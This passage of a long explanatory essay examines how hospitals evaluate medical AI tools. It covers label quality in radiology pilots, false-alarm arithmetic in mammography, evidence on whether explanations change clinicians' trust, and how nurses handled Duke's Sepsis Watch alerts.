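The two articles describe this fault differently. The 2021 article lists biopsy results as the tool's labels. The 2023 article, which appears to describe the same tool, reports that the labels came from a panel of radiologists who each judged a single mammogram. If the labels came from biopsies, the tool's score of 0.93 could be sound, but its lead over the radiologists would be exaggerated, because they had less information than they would have at work. If the labels came from the panel, the score measures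 agreement with radiologists who lacked that information. A hospital choosing a tool needs to know which labels were used.

### "How good we are"

The managers then began to doubt their own labels. The neuroradiologists looked again at the outline a senior colleague had drawn and saw patchy areas in the core of the tumour. When they discussed how each would have drawn it, their approaches varied widely. Neuroradiologists have several methods for outlining a tumour, which give different results, and they do not agree on which is correct. Bone age labels also vary, because hospitals use different atlases and the same radiologist may give a different age on a second reading. Nadia said of her profession, "I have no idea how good we are".

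A biopsy or several years of follow-up is a strong standard for checking a breast cancer diagnosis. But most women never have a biopsy, and one manager noted that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong, so the pilot's three-month follow-up was too short. If a woman does not come back, it is also hard to tell whether her diagnosis was right. She may have recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or got worse and gone to another doctor.

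Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' discovery by distinguishing *know-what* from *know-how*. Know-what is knowledge that an expert can state or write down, such as the verdict "malignant". Know-how is the practised skill that produces the verdict. For a breast radiologist, it includes comparing images from different years, ordering an ultrasound, feeling a lump and deciding when a doubtful case needs another image. A label records only the verdict. The profession puts great weight on know-how, since a radiologist sued over a wrong diagnosis can defend herself by showing that she followed accepted practice. Yet it was judging software only by how often its verdicts matched other verdicts.

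When independent evidence such as a biopsy can show whether software's answers are right, it is reasonable to argue that the software doesn't need to work like a radiologist. That argument is much weaker for bone age or the edge of a tumour, where the only check on an answer is another expert's answer. But the study doesn't show that know-how makes the experts right, either. Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect 10% to 20% of cases, and they had no patient outcomes to check the experts' answers against.

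### Why the managers tolerated some errors

The tool whose pilot went most visibly wrong went forward, while the mammography tool did not, so accuracy alone cannot explain the decisions. The managers also considered how good the existing method was and what would happen after a mistake.

Brain tumour specialists thought poorly of their current way of measuring tumours, and one said almost anything would be better. They and the bone-age managers saw the tools as a way to explore and perhaps improve methods that had no firm standard. The chest managers accepted errors because their tool only changed the order of the queue. If it wrongly marked an X-ray urgent, a radiologist would still read it with her usual care, only sooner. One manager accepted such mistakes as long as the tool didn't miss truly urgent cases, but the article does not report how often it missed one. The department chair had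 also already given his approval.

For the breast managers, the risks were greater and the potential benefits smaller. A tool that wrongly called a lesion benign could delay cancer treatment, and a false alarm could lead to costs and needless procedures. The ultrasound tool also required the radiologist to draw a box around each lesion in two views. Because the managers could not show that either tool helped, they could not justify the added risk. According to the 2023 article, they decided to work with the hospital's own data scientists on a new breast cancer tool with better labels.

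### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose a tool answers yes or no on 100 scans and matches the label on 95 of them. The labels are experts' opinions, and 85 of them are correct. The tool is then right on between 80 and 90 scans, depending on how many of its five mismatches fall on wrong labels.

The tool disagrees with the label on five scans. If all five are among the 15 scans with wrong labels, the tool is right on those five and on all 85 with correct labels, which makes 90. If all five are among the scans with correct labels, the tool is right on only 80. When the disagreements fall at random, the expected figure is 81.5:

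0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

If 15 of every 100 labels are wrong, a tool that scores 95% against them may be right anywhere from 80% to 90% of the time, and the score alone can't narrow that range. The wrong labels distort comparisons with human readers even more, because a radiologist who was right about every scan would match only 85% of the labels and score ten points below the tool in the published results.

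The calculation requires a known error rate for the labels, which hospitals rarely have, but they can measure how often labellers agree with one another. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently, and treated the majority's answer as correct. Three other radiologists then read the same images. They matched the label about 95% of the time where all five labellers had agreed, but 63% of the time where the labellers had split three to two. Random guessing would have matched it 50% of the time.

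When radiologists are split on a case, many of them will disagree with its label. If three of every five give the answer used as the label, another radiologist with similar training will match it about 60% of the time. Over 100 such cases, her chance of matching at least 80 labels is about 1 in 60,000, however competent she is.

A developer who tested a weak tool mostly on contested cases, where the labellers disagreed, could truthfully report near-expert performance. Elangovan and colleagues tested Gemini 3 and GPT 5.1, general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, on whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube. When the labellers were unanimous, both models matched the label 72% of the time and the radiologists matched it 98% of the time. On contested images, the models matched it 62% and 60% of the time and the radiologists 67%.

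Elangovan and colleagues recommend that developers report results separately for each level of agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. This would have helped the managers at Urbanside, who knew that the bone-age labels were an average of three opinions but not how much the three had differed. However, some of the groups are small. Among the X-rays where the labellers agreed on whether the heart was enlarged, only about six showed an enlarged heart, so the models' poor result there could easily change with a few more images. Unanimous labels can also be wrong, since five radiologists can all miss the same tumour.

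### How developers choose their labels

Developers know about many of these problems. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025), Högberg interviewed 15 researchers who build medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, and watched some of them at work. One had neurologists paint every region of the brain by hand on each scan, which could take a whole day for one brain. Others took labels from existing records, which takes less work but leaves gaps. A researcher who worked with diagnosis codes said that doctors use perhaps a hundred of the thousands that exist. Another, who was training software to find abnormalities on ultrasound images, said that someone might have seen an abnormality without noting it.

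The researchers also ranked their sources. One trusted pathologists, who examine tissue, more than radiologists reading images of the same case. Niclas, who was building a model to predict breast cancer, referred to studies in which one hospital was up to four times as accurate as another. His team therefore preferred data from university hospitals. It also gave more weight to a woman's health five years after a mammogram than to the original reading of the mammogram.

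A tool can be right more often than the labels it learned from. In the calculation above, it is right on 90 scans and its labels on 85. Another researcher's claim to Högberg, that a machine cannot be better than the doctor whose opinions serve as its ground truth, is therefore not strictly true. If labellers make scattered mistakes, a network trained on many cases may learn the correct pattern despite them. It cannot do so if the labellers all make the same mistake, for example because none of them saw the earlier mammograms. Experts cannot tell which has happened from a score against the same labels.

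Some choices about labels have little to do with medicine. *Ground Truth Or Dare* (2023), a study by Zając and colleagues of three health-technology organisations, examined how teams decide what the labels should be before anyone starts labelling. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that people construct every ground truth, summarizes the influences they found. The external influences are regulations, commercial and operational demands, and the setting in which the tool will be made and used. The internal ones are differences in knowledge among the people involved and the limits of the labelling process. A hospital cannot learn about any of these influences from the phrase "labelled by expert radiologists" in a brochure.

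Pathologists face the same difficulty as radiologists. When they examine bone marrow samples for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, they disagree more than in most other areas of pathology, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026). The paper also notes that researchers have found wrong labels in public collections of medical images, which developers use to train new tools.

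### Testing a tool on local patients

Few manufacturers have published trials on patients, so a hospital's own pilot may be the only test on people like those it treats, and it can reveal faults that no published score would show. One researcher in Högberg's study had tumour images from only one hospital and one brand of scanner, and she worried that her network would learn to recognize disease only on that brand's images. Developers can add noise or artificial images to reduce this risk, but a hospital with a different scanner has to try the tool to find out whether that worked.

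A local pilot also lets the hospital decide what should count as a positive result. The chest managers at Urbanside changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", because this changed how many X-rays went to the top of the queue.

But the pilot needs good labels too, and Urbanside's were no better than the developers' and sometimes worse. For most breast cases, Urbanside used one radiologist's opinion as the label instead of a published standard of biopsy or long follow-up. A poor result in such a pilot could mean that the tool was bad, the local radiologist was wrong, or both answers were acceptable. A small hospital might rate a tool lower for disagreeing with its own less accurate readers.

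The number of cases matters as well. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that someone who answers ten yes-or-no cases at random has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right. On 100 cases, the chance of getting 80 or more right is practically nil. A screening tool needs far more than 100 cases. If 10 women in every 1,000 have cancer, the hospital would need 5,000 mammograms to test the tool on 50 cancers. It would then have to wait at least a year to discover most of the cancers that both the tool and the radiologist had missed. Only a large hospital or a group of hospitals could easily do this for every tool it considers.

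### Can this scrutiny replace an explanation?

Clinicians want to know general facts about a tool as well as the reasons for its individual results. Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about the tool's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had optimized it to do, and its "subjective point-of-view", meaning the medical standards its answers reflect. They compared this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to call borderline tissue cancerous can allow for that without hearing the reasoning in each case.

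That study recorded only what pathologists wanted. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) prepared introductory material for a medical AI assistant, gave it to pathologists in a study deployment, and reported that the material affected how they used the assistant.

Information about labels can sometimes explain a result that a heat map would not. Dr. D, the children's radiologist, could not explain a bone age of 11 years 8 months. The published labels for the bone-age tool in the pilot were averages of three radiologists' estimates. If two radiologists estimate 12 years and one estimates 11, the average is exactly 11 years 8 months. If Dr. D's tool had labels of this kind, its precision may have come partly from averaging, and she could reasonably have ignored the months.

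An explanation of a single result would not have exposed the fault in the mammography test. A heat map could have shown which area led to a high score, but not that the radiologists in the test had been denied the earlier images. Lebovitz and colleagues make the same point about explainable AI in general. They think it could help managers notice that a tool ignores something experts consider important, or that it relies on different parts of the image each time it classifies similar cases. But it cannot make up for unreliable labels or a profession's lack of an agreed standard.

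The radiologists who read the scans also need to know what the managers found. The managers learned about the labels in long meetings with data scientists, and a radiologist who uses the tool may know none of it. Even if she knew all of it, some results would still puzzle her, such as the breast tool's choice between flecks of calcium that looked identical. She could use the quality of the labels and the tool's record on local patients to estimate how often to expect a false mark, but not to determine whether a particular mark was false.

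## Do missing explanations lead experts to dismiss a tool?

When specialists disregard an AI tool, people often blame the lack of explanations, reasoning that a radiologist who can't see why the software marked a spot has no grounds to believe it. But specialists can dismiss a tool in several ways. A radiologist may reject one result after comparing it with the images. She may reject a type of result, such as every mark on scar tissue, because such marks have nearly always been wrong. Or she may ignore the tool altogether.

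Rejecting a single wrong result is part of a radiologist's job. Rejecting a whole type of result is sensible if almost none of those results are useful, but dangerous if they include the cancers she tends to miss. Ignoring the tool altogether loses everything it could add. The breast radiologists at Urbanside still opened their tool's results, but the type of mark they dismissed had grown to cover most of what the tool produced.

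### One real alarm in nineteen

False alarms could produce the same behaviour even if every result came with a reason. Suppose that 1,000 women attend breast screening and 6 of them have cancer, a lower rate than in the earlier lung cancer example. A tool with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity marks 5.4 of the 6 on average, and also 99.4 of the 994 women without cancer. Its positive predictive value is then:

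5.4 / (5.4 + 99.4) = 0.052

About one alarm in 19 marks a real cancer. Far fewer help the radiologist, because she would have seen most of those cancers anyway. If she finds 5 of every 6 cancers alone, and the tool marks nine in ten of those she misses, as it does with the others, she must check about 116 marked mammograms for each extra cancer found. At 100 patients a day, the tool would help her find one extra cancer about every 11 working days. The real interval is probably longer, since a tumour that she overlooks may be hard for the tool to find too.

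Explaining each mark would not remove any of the 99 false alarms, but it could help her discard them faster. If she could discard half of them at a glance, about 50 false alarms and 5 real ones would remain, or one real alarm for every 10 false ones. An explanation's value therefore depends on how well it helps her tell real alarms from false ones.

*From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI. All 18 named speed and time saved as a factor in whether they would use a tool, 17 named accuracy and reliability as a factor in their trust, and 9 mentioned transparency. Three would accept some false positives if they could check them quickly and the tool caught things a person might miss. Two would refuse even a very accurate tool if it slowed them down a lot.

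Those numbers show how many people raised a topic in a half-hour interview, not how much each factor matters during a shift. Volunteers for such a study may also like AI more than their colleagues do. The radiologists who wanted transparency mostly wanted the kind of working knowledge they have of an MRI scanner, enough to recognize when something has gone wrong, rather than full technical detail.

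### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast radiologists in the United States were dismissing most of the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD) long before neural networks arrived. The FDA approved the first CAD system for mammograms in 1998. In 2001 Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 screening mammograms at a community breast centre, where radiologists read each mammogram first without the CAD marks and then with them. Looking again with the marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, but the radiologists dismissed about 97% of the marks.

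Other clinics did not see the same gain. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues reported that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth at facilities that adopted CAD, with no clear gain in sensitivity. Some radiologists there were evidently following false marks. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms and found that radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it.

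These figures fit a habit of dismissing marks, which frequent false alarms could easily create. A radiologist who dismisses 97 marks in 100 is right almost every time and seldom hears about the exceptions, so dismissal comes to seem safe. But CAD marks also came without explanations, and none of these studies recorded what the radiologists were thinking, so they cannot show whether the false alarms or the missing explanations did more to form the habit.

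### A tool whose alarms are usually right

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung. A large health system introduced the tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists but go back to 2012, so the figures on how radiologists responded to the tool come only from the 53,880 scans with an AI result and the 187 radiologists who worked in the AI period.

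The tool flagged about one scan in ten, and radiologists confirmed 84% of the flags. When it found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time. With each flag they saw an orange alert and a key image with a heat map over the suspicious area, which is a limited form of explanation. They still rejected about 30% of flags in the first year, but only about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off.

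A lack of heat maps cannot explain the early rejections, and new explanations probably do not account for the later fall in rejections, since the tool's core functions stayed the same throughout. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or may have started deferring to the tool without checking. The vendor also improved the interface, linking it more closely to the reading queue and image viewer, which could have made flags easier to check or just harder to overlook.

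Fear of missing a clot may have added pressure to agree. Patients can add to that pressure. For *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 American adults to imagine a lung cancer screening result. On a six-point scale, agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.01 when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, and between 4.55 and 4.63 when the radiologist agreed with the AI or recommended more testing. The scans were imagined, but a radiologist who expects such reactions has a reason to accept a doubtful flag.

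A rough calculation suggests that radiologists' growing willingness to accept flags does not fully explain why they rejected fewer. Rejected flags fell from about 3.2% of all scans in the first year (30% of the 10.7% that the tool flagged) to 1.3% by the second. If radiologists had simply started to accept flags they would once have rejected, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should have risen by nearly two percentage points, but the researchers saw no discernible change. The flags may have improved, or radiologists may have diagnosed fewer clots that the tool had not flagged. However, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot ranged from 7% to 14% over the years, so a two-point rise could have gone unnoticed.

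Second scans within 30 days give only limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the tool had been right. Among patients who returned after a radiologist had rejected a flag, radiologist and tool agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. Those percentages could come from as few as 26 patients, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

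Radiologists also differed widely around the average. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of flags to rejecting none. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30%, then rose to about 50% by the fifth year. The radiologists at that percentile were not necessarily the same people each year, and some saw few flags. Rejecting one flag out of two is enough to produce a 50% rate.

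Radiologists may have disagreed with the tool in different ways. The researchers used the software's logs to measure how often each radiologist rested the pointer on the flagged image. Those who did so for about 26% of flags agreed with the tool most often, 91% of the time. Those who did so for 8% of flags and those who did so for 45% each agreed only 81% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypassed the tool, while the 45% group examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. But nobody watched either group, and a radiologist can see an alert without resting the pointer on it.

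### What changes when the tool gives reasons

The best support for the idea that missing explanations cause dismissal comes from earlier work on automation. In three studies cited by Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) in *Critical Engagement*, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people quickly came to distrust an automated aid, and to stop using it, if it failed in a way they could not explain. On that account, each false mark that a radiologist cannot explain would add to their distrust of a diagnostic tool.

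If missing explanations lead experts to dismiss a tool, adding explanations should restore trust, and clinicians often do report more trust when they get them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven medical imaging studies. Explanations raised trust in four, had little or no effect in two, and had an unclear effect in one. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) describes many studies with a similar result, and two in which explanations mattered most when the AI and the clinician disagreed. But a doctor who reports more trust on a questionnaire may still make the same decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), trust hardly depended on whether the AI's reasons overlapped with the clinician's own (the correlation was 0.087, where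 1 would be perfect).

Experiments that measure diagnoses give more mixed results. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned hospital clinicians in 13 American states to see AI predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). The clinicians read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patient Safety Learning's summary of the same title (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided level, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points and explanations did not restore it.

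*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some physicians saw the part of the image behind the advice highlighted, and others saw typical examples of the diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the highlighted area were correct 92.8% of the time and those who saw examples 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. With either explanation, then, about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong, because physicians followed it or made a different error. In both experiments the danger was too much acceptance rather than dismissal.

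Explanations did help in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, where radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% for radiologists with explained AI and 79.1% for those with unexplained AI. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases. If that rate is the sensitivity, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which occurred on about 23% of healthy lungs with explanations and 32% without. The screening arithmetic would lead one to hope for this benefit, although radiologists in an experiment have more time to read explanations than those with 100 patients waiting.

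The newest work does not settle this question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it reviewed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The added gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, so nearly all the benefit came from the unexplained prediction.

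An explanation can also give a radiologist better grounds to reject a result. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) tested three types of explanation for software that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type helped radiologists verify individual lesions. Their confidence in the AI rose when the explanation matched what they saw and fell when it exposed an error. Another type followed clinical reasoning most closely and earned the most trust, but took more mental effort. Adding explanations may therefore not make radiologists more likely to accept a tool, and it shouldn't if the tool is poor.

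### Accepting part of the advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) examined decisions as well as ratings. The study used a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model sorts patients into 750 states by their vital signs and laboratory results. For each state it recommends a dose of intravenous fluids and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. No test can confirm this advice the way a biopsy can confirm a cancer diagnosis.

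Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each made decisions about four patients from hospital records while thinking aloud. They treated the first patient without AI, then saw a plain-text recommendation for the second. For the third, a chart showed the five measurements that most influenced how the model classified the patient's state. For the fourth, the recommendation came with a ranking of five treatments and how often clinicians had used each. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done, so the participants had reason to disagree with it.

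Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the AI in all their decisions. Twelve, the largest group, did what the researchers call negotiation. They might give the recommended fluids but not the drug, or agree to the drug but wait a couple of hours to see whether fluids worked. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation in full, and two always accepted at least part of it. A record of only agreements and overrides would have missed much of this variation.

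The explanations changed clinicians' opinions of the advice more than their treatment choices. Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the measurement chart than when it was plain text. Yet they chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time in every format, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. The explanations also seemed to make the cases feel harder. One clinician had assumed that the model was responding to central venous pressure, but the chart highlighted blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the clinician had to puzzle over the difference. Another rejected a recommendation for fluids because low blood urea nitrogen gave no reason to prefer them to vasopressors.

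The chart could not have resolved that objection, because it showed why the model had placed the patient in a particular state but not why that state called for fluids. Clinicians also disagreed with the advice itself. One compared a recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven said they would examine the patient or use bedside tests, such as ultrasound, which would give them information the model lacked. Rejecting one result can also lead a clinician to doubt all of them. When the tool recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low, one clinician said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI".

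Every clinician saw the formats in the same order, so practice with the system may have affected the ratings. With only 24 decisions per format, the agreement figures are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of explanations. But missing explanations are unlikely to be the only reason these clinicians ignored the advice, since seven of them did so even when shown the reasons for it.

### The case for reasons even if they do not raise acceptance

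Lim and colleagues instead defend transparency because it makes *critical engagement* possible, in which practitioners assess the AI's reasons and decide whether to change their own judgement. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment, but a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. She can also use what she learned with future patients.

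Lim and colleagues argue that a clinician faces a dilemma when an opaque model is more accurate than she is. She can keep her own judgement, which is probably the worse one, or abandon it without knowing what was wrong with it. If she abandons it, she loses some of her integrity, in the sense of loyalty to her own convictions. Lim and colleagues do not claim that this settles whether a hospital should choose a transparent model, since the hospital must also weigh any accuracy it would lose.

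Lim and colleagues consider the objection that a true explanation may be useless. In an example they take from Muralidharan and colleagues, an AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy largely because the patient likes badminton. They answer that developers should design explanations around medically relevant reasons, and that doctors need training to use them. They also object to the view that any sound justification would do, even one that does not describe how the model reached its answer, because a skilled speaker can justify almost anything. That worry applies directly to the written rationales of language models. Their argument therefore covers only explanations that closely match how the model works, which excludes many heat maps.

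Their dilemma arises only if the tool is more reliable than the doctor. A breast radiologist hardly risks her integrity by dismissing a mark when only one in 19 is right. Their example also omits the option of re-examining the scan. The chest radiologists at Urbanside could not see the tool's reasons, but they returned to the scan and found their own. The tool's reasons matter most when it is accurate and the expert has little other evidence to check. Screening mammography with frequent false alarms meets neither condition.

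### How often do experts ignore a tool altogether?

There is little direct evidence of experts dismissing a tool entirely. The clearest cases are the seven intensive-care clinicians, who each ignored three recommendations in a single session with a system they had never used before. In the embolism study, even the radiologists who interacted least with the alerts agreed with most of them, though the researchers could not tell whether these radiologists had used the alerts. Elsewhere, experts mostly rejected particular results or types of result, and when experiments gave them wrong advice, many accepted it.

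Missing explanations probably make experts more likely to dismiss a tool in some settings, especially after errors they cannot account for. But the number of false marks better explains the habits of breast radiologists, and missing explanations do not fit the case of the embolism tool, whose flags users came to accept without any reported change in what the flags explained. A firm answer would need a trial in ordinary practice that gave only some radiologists reasons with their results and counted how many in each group still looked at the results over many months. The trial would also have to separate radiologists' choice to ignore a tool from practical obstacles to using it.

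## How do hospital staff handle unexplained alerts about patients?

Nurses and doctors on a ward receive AI alerts in the middle of other work, whereas a radiologist chooses when to open an AI result. Researchers have looked closely at alerts for sepsis. The early signs of sepsis are vague, and doctors must decide quickly who can go home with antibiotics and who needs intensive care. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley says doctors still miss a lot of patients with sepsis.

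### What a sepsis alert contains

A sepsis tool calculates a risk score from the patient's electronic record. One widely used tool comes from Epic, which sells hospital record systems. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its current version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication, procedures and past hospital use. The software updates the score with new data every 15 minutes in some hospitals and every hour in others. When the score passes a threshold, staff see a message or a coloured card.

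A radiologist can enlarge a spot that a lung tool has circled, but a sepsis score doesn't point to any place in the body. It combines many measurements taken over hours, each of which may look harmless. The doctor can reread the record, but the software has already used many of the numbers in it. She has to go to the patient for independent evidence, as the intensive-care clinicians who judged sepsis treatment advice wanted to do. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer gives examples of what the record leaves out, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk.

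Sepsis also has no test like a biopsy that could later confirm whether a patient had it. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) note in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that different definitions of sepsis identify different patients, and that experts who reviewed the same cases often disagreed about which patients had it.

### One alert at Duke

Duke University Hospital's earlier automatic sepsis warning popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. In 2016 a group of the hospital's doctors proposed a new attempt, which became Sepsis Watch. Sendak and colleagues, who include the tool's developers, describe a neural network that estimates the chance that a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. They trained it on over 32 million data points from the hospital's own records.

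Suppose a man comes to the emergency department with a cough. Every hour the software recalculates his score. When it rises above 60%, his card turns red and moves to the top of a list on an iPad. A rapid response nurse, who normally goes to patients whose condition suddenly worsens, watches the list from another part of the hospital and has never seen him. She phones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that he needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves his card to a treatment page and checks that the team completes the dozens of steps that national guidelines list for the first six hours. If the doctor disagrees, she moves the card to a page for patients the doctor has ruled out. She is not allowed to diagnose or treat him herself.

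At the 60% threshold, the positive predictive value was 20%, so about four in five red cards were false alarms. The cards did not explain the score. The developers had not tried to add an explanation, partly because users could not reliably follow how the network relates its inputs to its output, and partly because hospitals treat sepsis in a standard way whatever its cause. The developers also argued that doctors routinely use blood tests without knowing how the laboratory machine works.

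Sepsis Watch is only partly comparable to a blood test. As Sendak and colleagues acknowledge, regulators make sure that laboratory tests are reliable, and doctors know the tests' sensitivity and specificity. Duke had to produce its own evidence for Sepsis Watch. The team ran the tool silently for three months, showed staff past cases that it had flagged hours before doctors diagnosed them, and wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet in the style of a drug label. The sheet warned against using the tool in intensive care without further evaluation and stated that it does not explain high scores.

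### What the nurses added

Emergency doctors wanted to know why the software had picked out a patient. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm".

Before calling a doctor about an alert, the nurses opened the patient's chart and read the complaint, history, test results and notes, a step the designers had not planned. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. One nurse said that in a typical call she introduces herself, asks how the doctor is, and names the patient at high risk. She mentions his cough and the blood test and antibiotics he has already had, and then asks, "Are you thinking sepsis?" She shows the doctor that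 she has looked at the case, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Nurses also avoided calling during shift changes, asked whether it was a good time to talk, and saved up several patients for one call.

The nurse's facts were a reason to consider sepsis, but they did not explain the score, which the network may have based on something else. Lim and colleagues object to justifications that do not describe how a model reached its answer. Their objection applies here only if the doctor mistakes the nurse's reading of the chart for an explanation of the score. Her check resembles the interrogation practices of Urbanside's chest radiologists, except that at Duke one person checked and another decided.

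This arrangement worked less well when the nurse had nothing to add. One nurse looked mainly for the emergency staff's notes, so a doctor could get a call repeating their own observations or a colleague's. An emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it brought no new information. Another had noticed that a call came about an hour after every order for blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, when the doctor had already thought of infection.

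Alerts were even harder to handle when a patient's card turned red but the chart looked normal. Doctors sometimes asked why a patient who did not look septic was at high risk, and the nurse had no evidence to offer. Early warnings are most useful for these patients, but many nurses felt uncomfortable calling and waited for more results. Others had to wait an hour or two because the doctor was resuscitating someone. At Duke, patients who developed sepsis did so on average about two hours after admission, so a delay that long could take up all the time the early warning provided.

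### Why this work went largely unrecognised

In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins call what the nurses did *repair work*, because the new tool had disturbed the usual relations between staff and the nurses had to mend them. The nurses now phoned senior doctors they had never worked with to suggest a diagnosis. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that some doctors at first suspected the calls were about lawsuits. Much of the repair work consisted of tact and patience, which Elish and Watkins describe as emotional labour.

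They argue that people credit AI to those who conceive and build it, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", and overlook the daily work that makes it function. At Duke, the chart reviews were also overlooked because they were not in the original plan, so nobody had set aside time for them or asked whether they were happening. The hospital learned of them largely because the developers had invited Elish, an anthropologist, to observe. Sendak told WIRED that her findings were more eye-opening and concerning than he had expected. His team changed its training and documents after feedback from Sarro and other nurses.

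Several nurses were proud of the role, and one preferred it to lifting and washing patients on the ward. But HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* quotes a report in the health news outlet STAT that described the effort as difficult and emotional, and as taking a toll on the nurses' well-being. The people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed may have viewed the programme more favourably than the average nurse, since all 15 volunteered and four had helped to design it.

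It is also unclear how much of any benefit came from the software. According to Royer (2020), who summarized the report, hospital managers said that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care, but Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls had done this by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds. One doctor interviewed imagined the Sepsis Watch staff looking down from upstairs and always half expected the phone to ring. If that vigilance improved care, nurses calling about patients chosen by a much simpler rule might have achieved some of the same improvement. A trial could test this by having nurses call two groups of doctors, with the neural network choosing the patients for only one group.

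### An alert that doctors answered themselves

Johns Hopkins researchers developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis tool that needed no telephone calls. It shows its alert in the patient's record, where a doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022).

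The sepsis alert system TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years and produced 31,591 alerts, about seven for every 100 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, whereas users of most systems respond to between 6% and 45% unless the hospital employs dedicated staff. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

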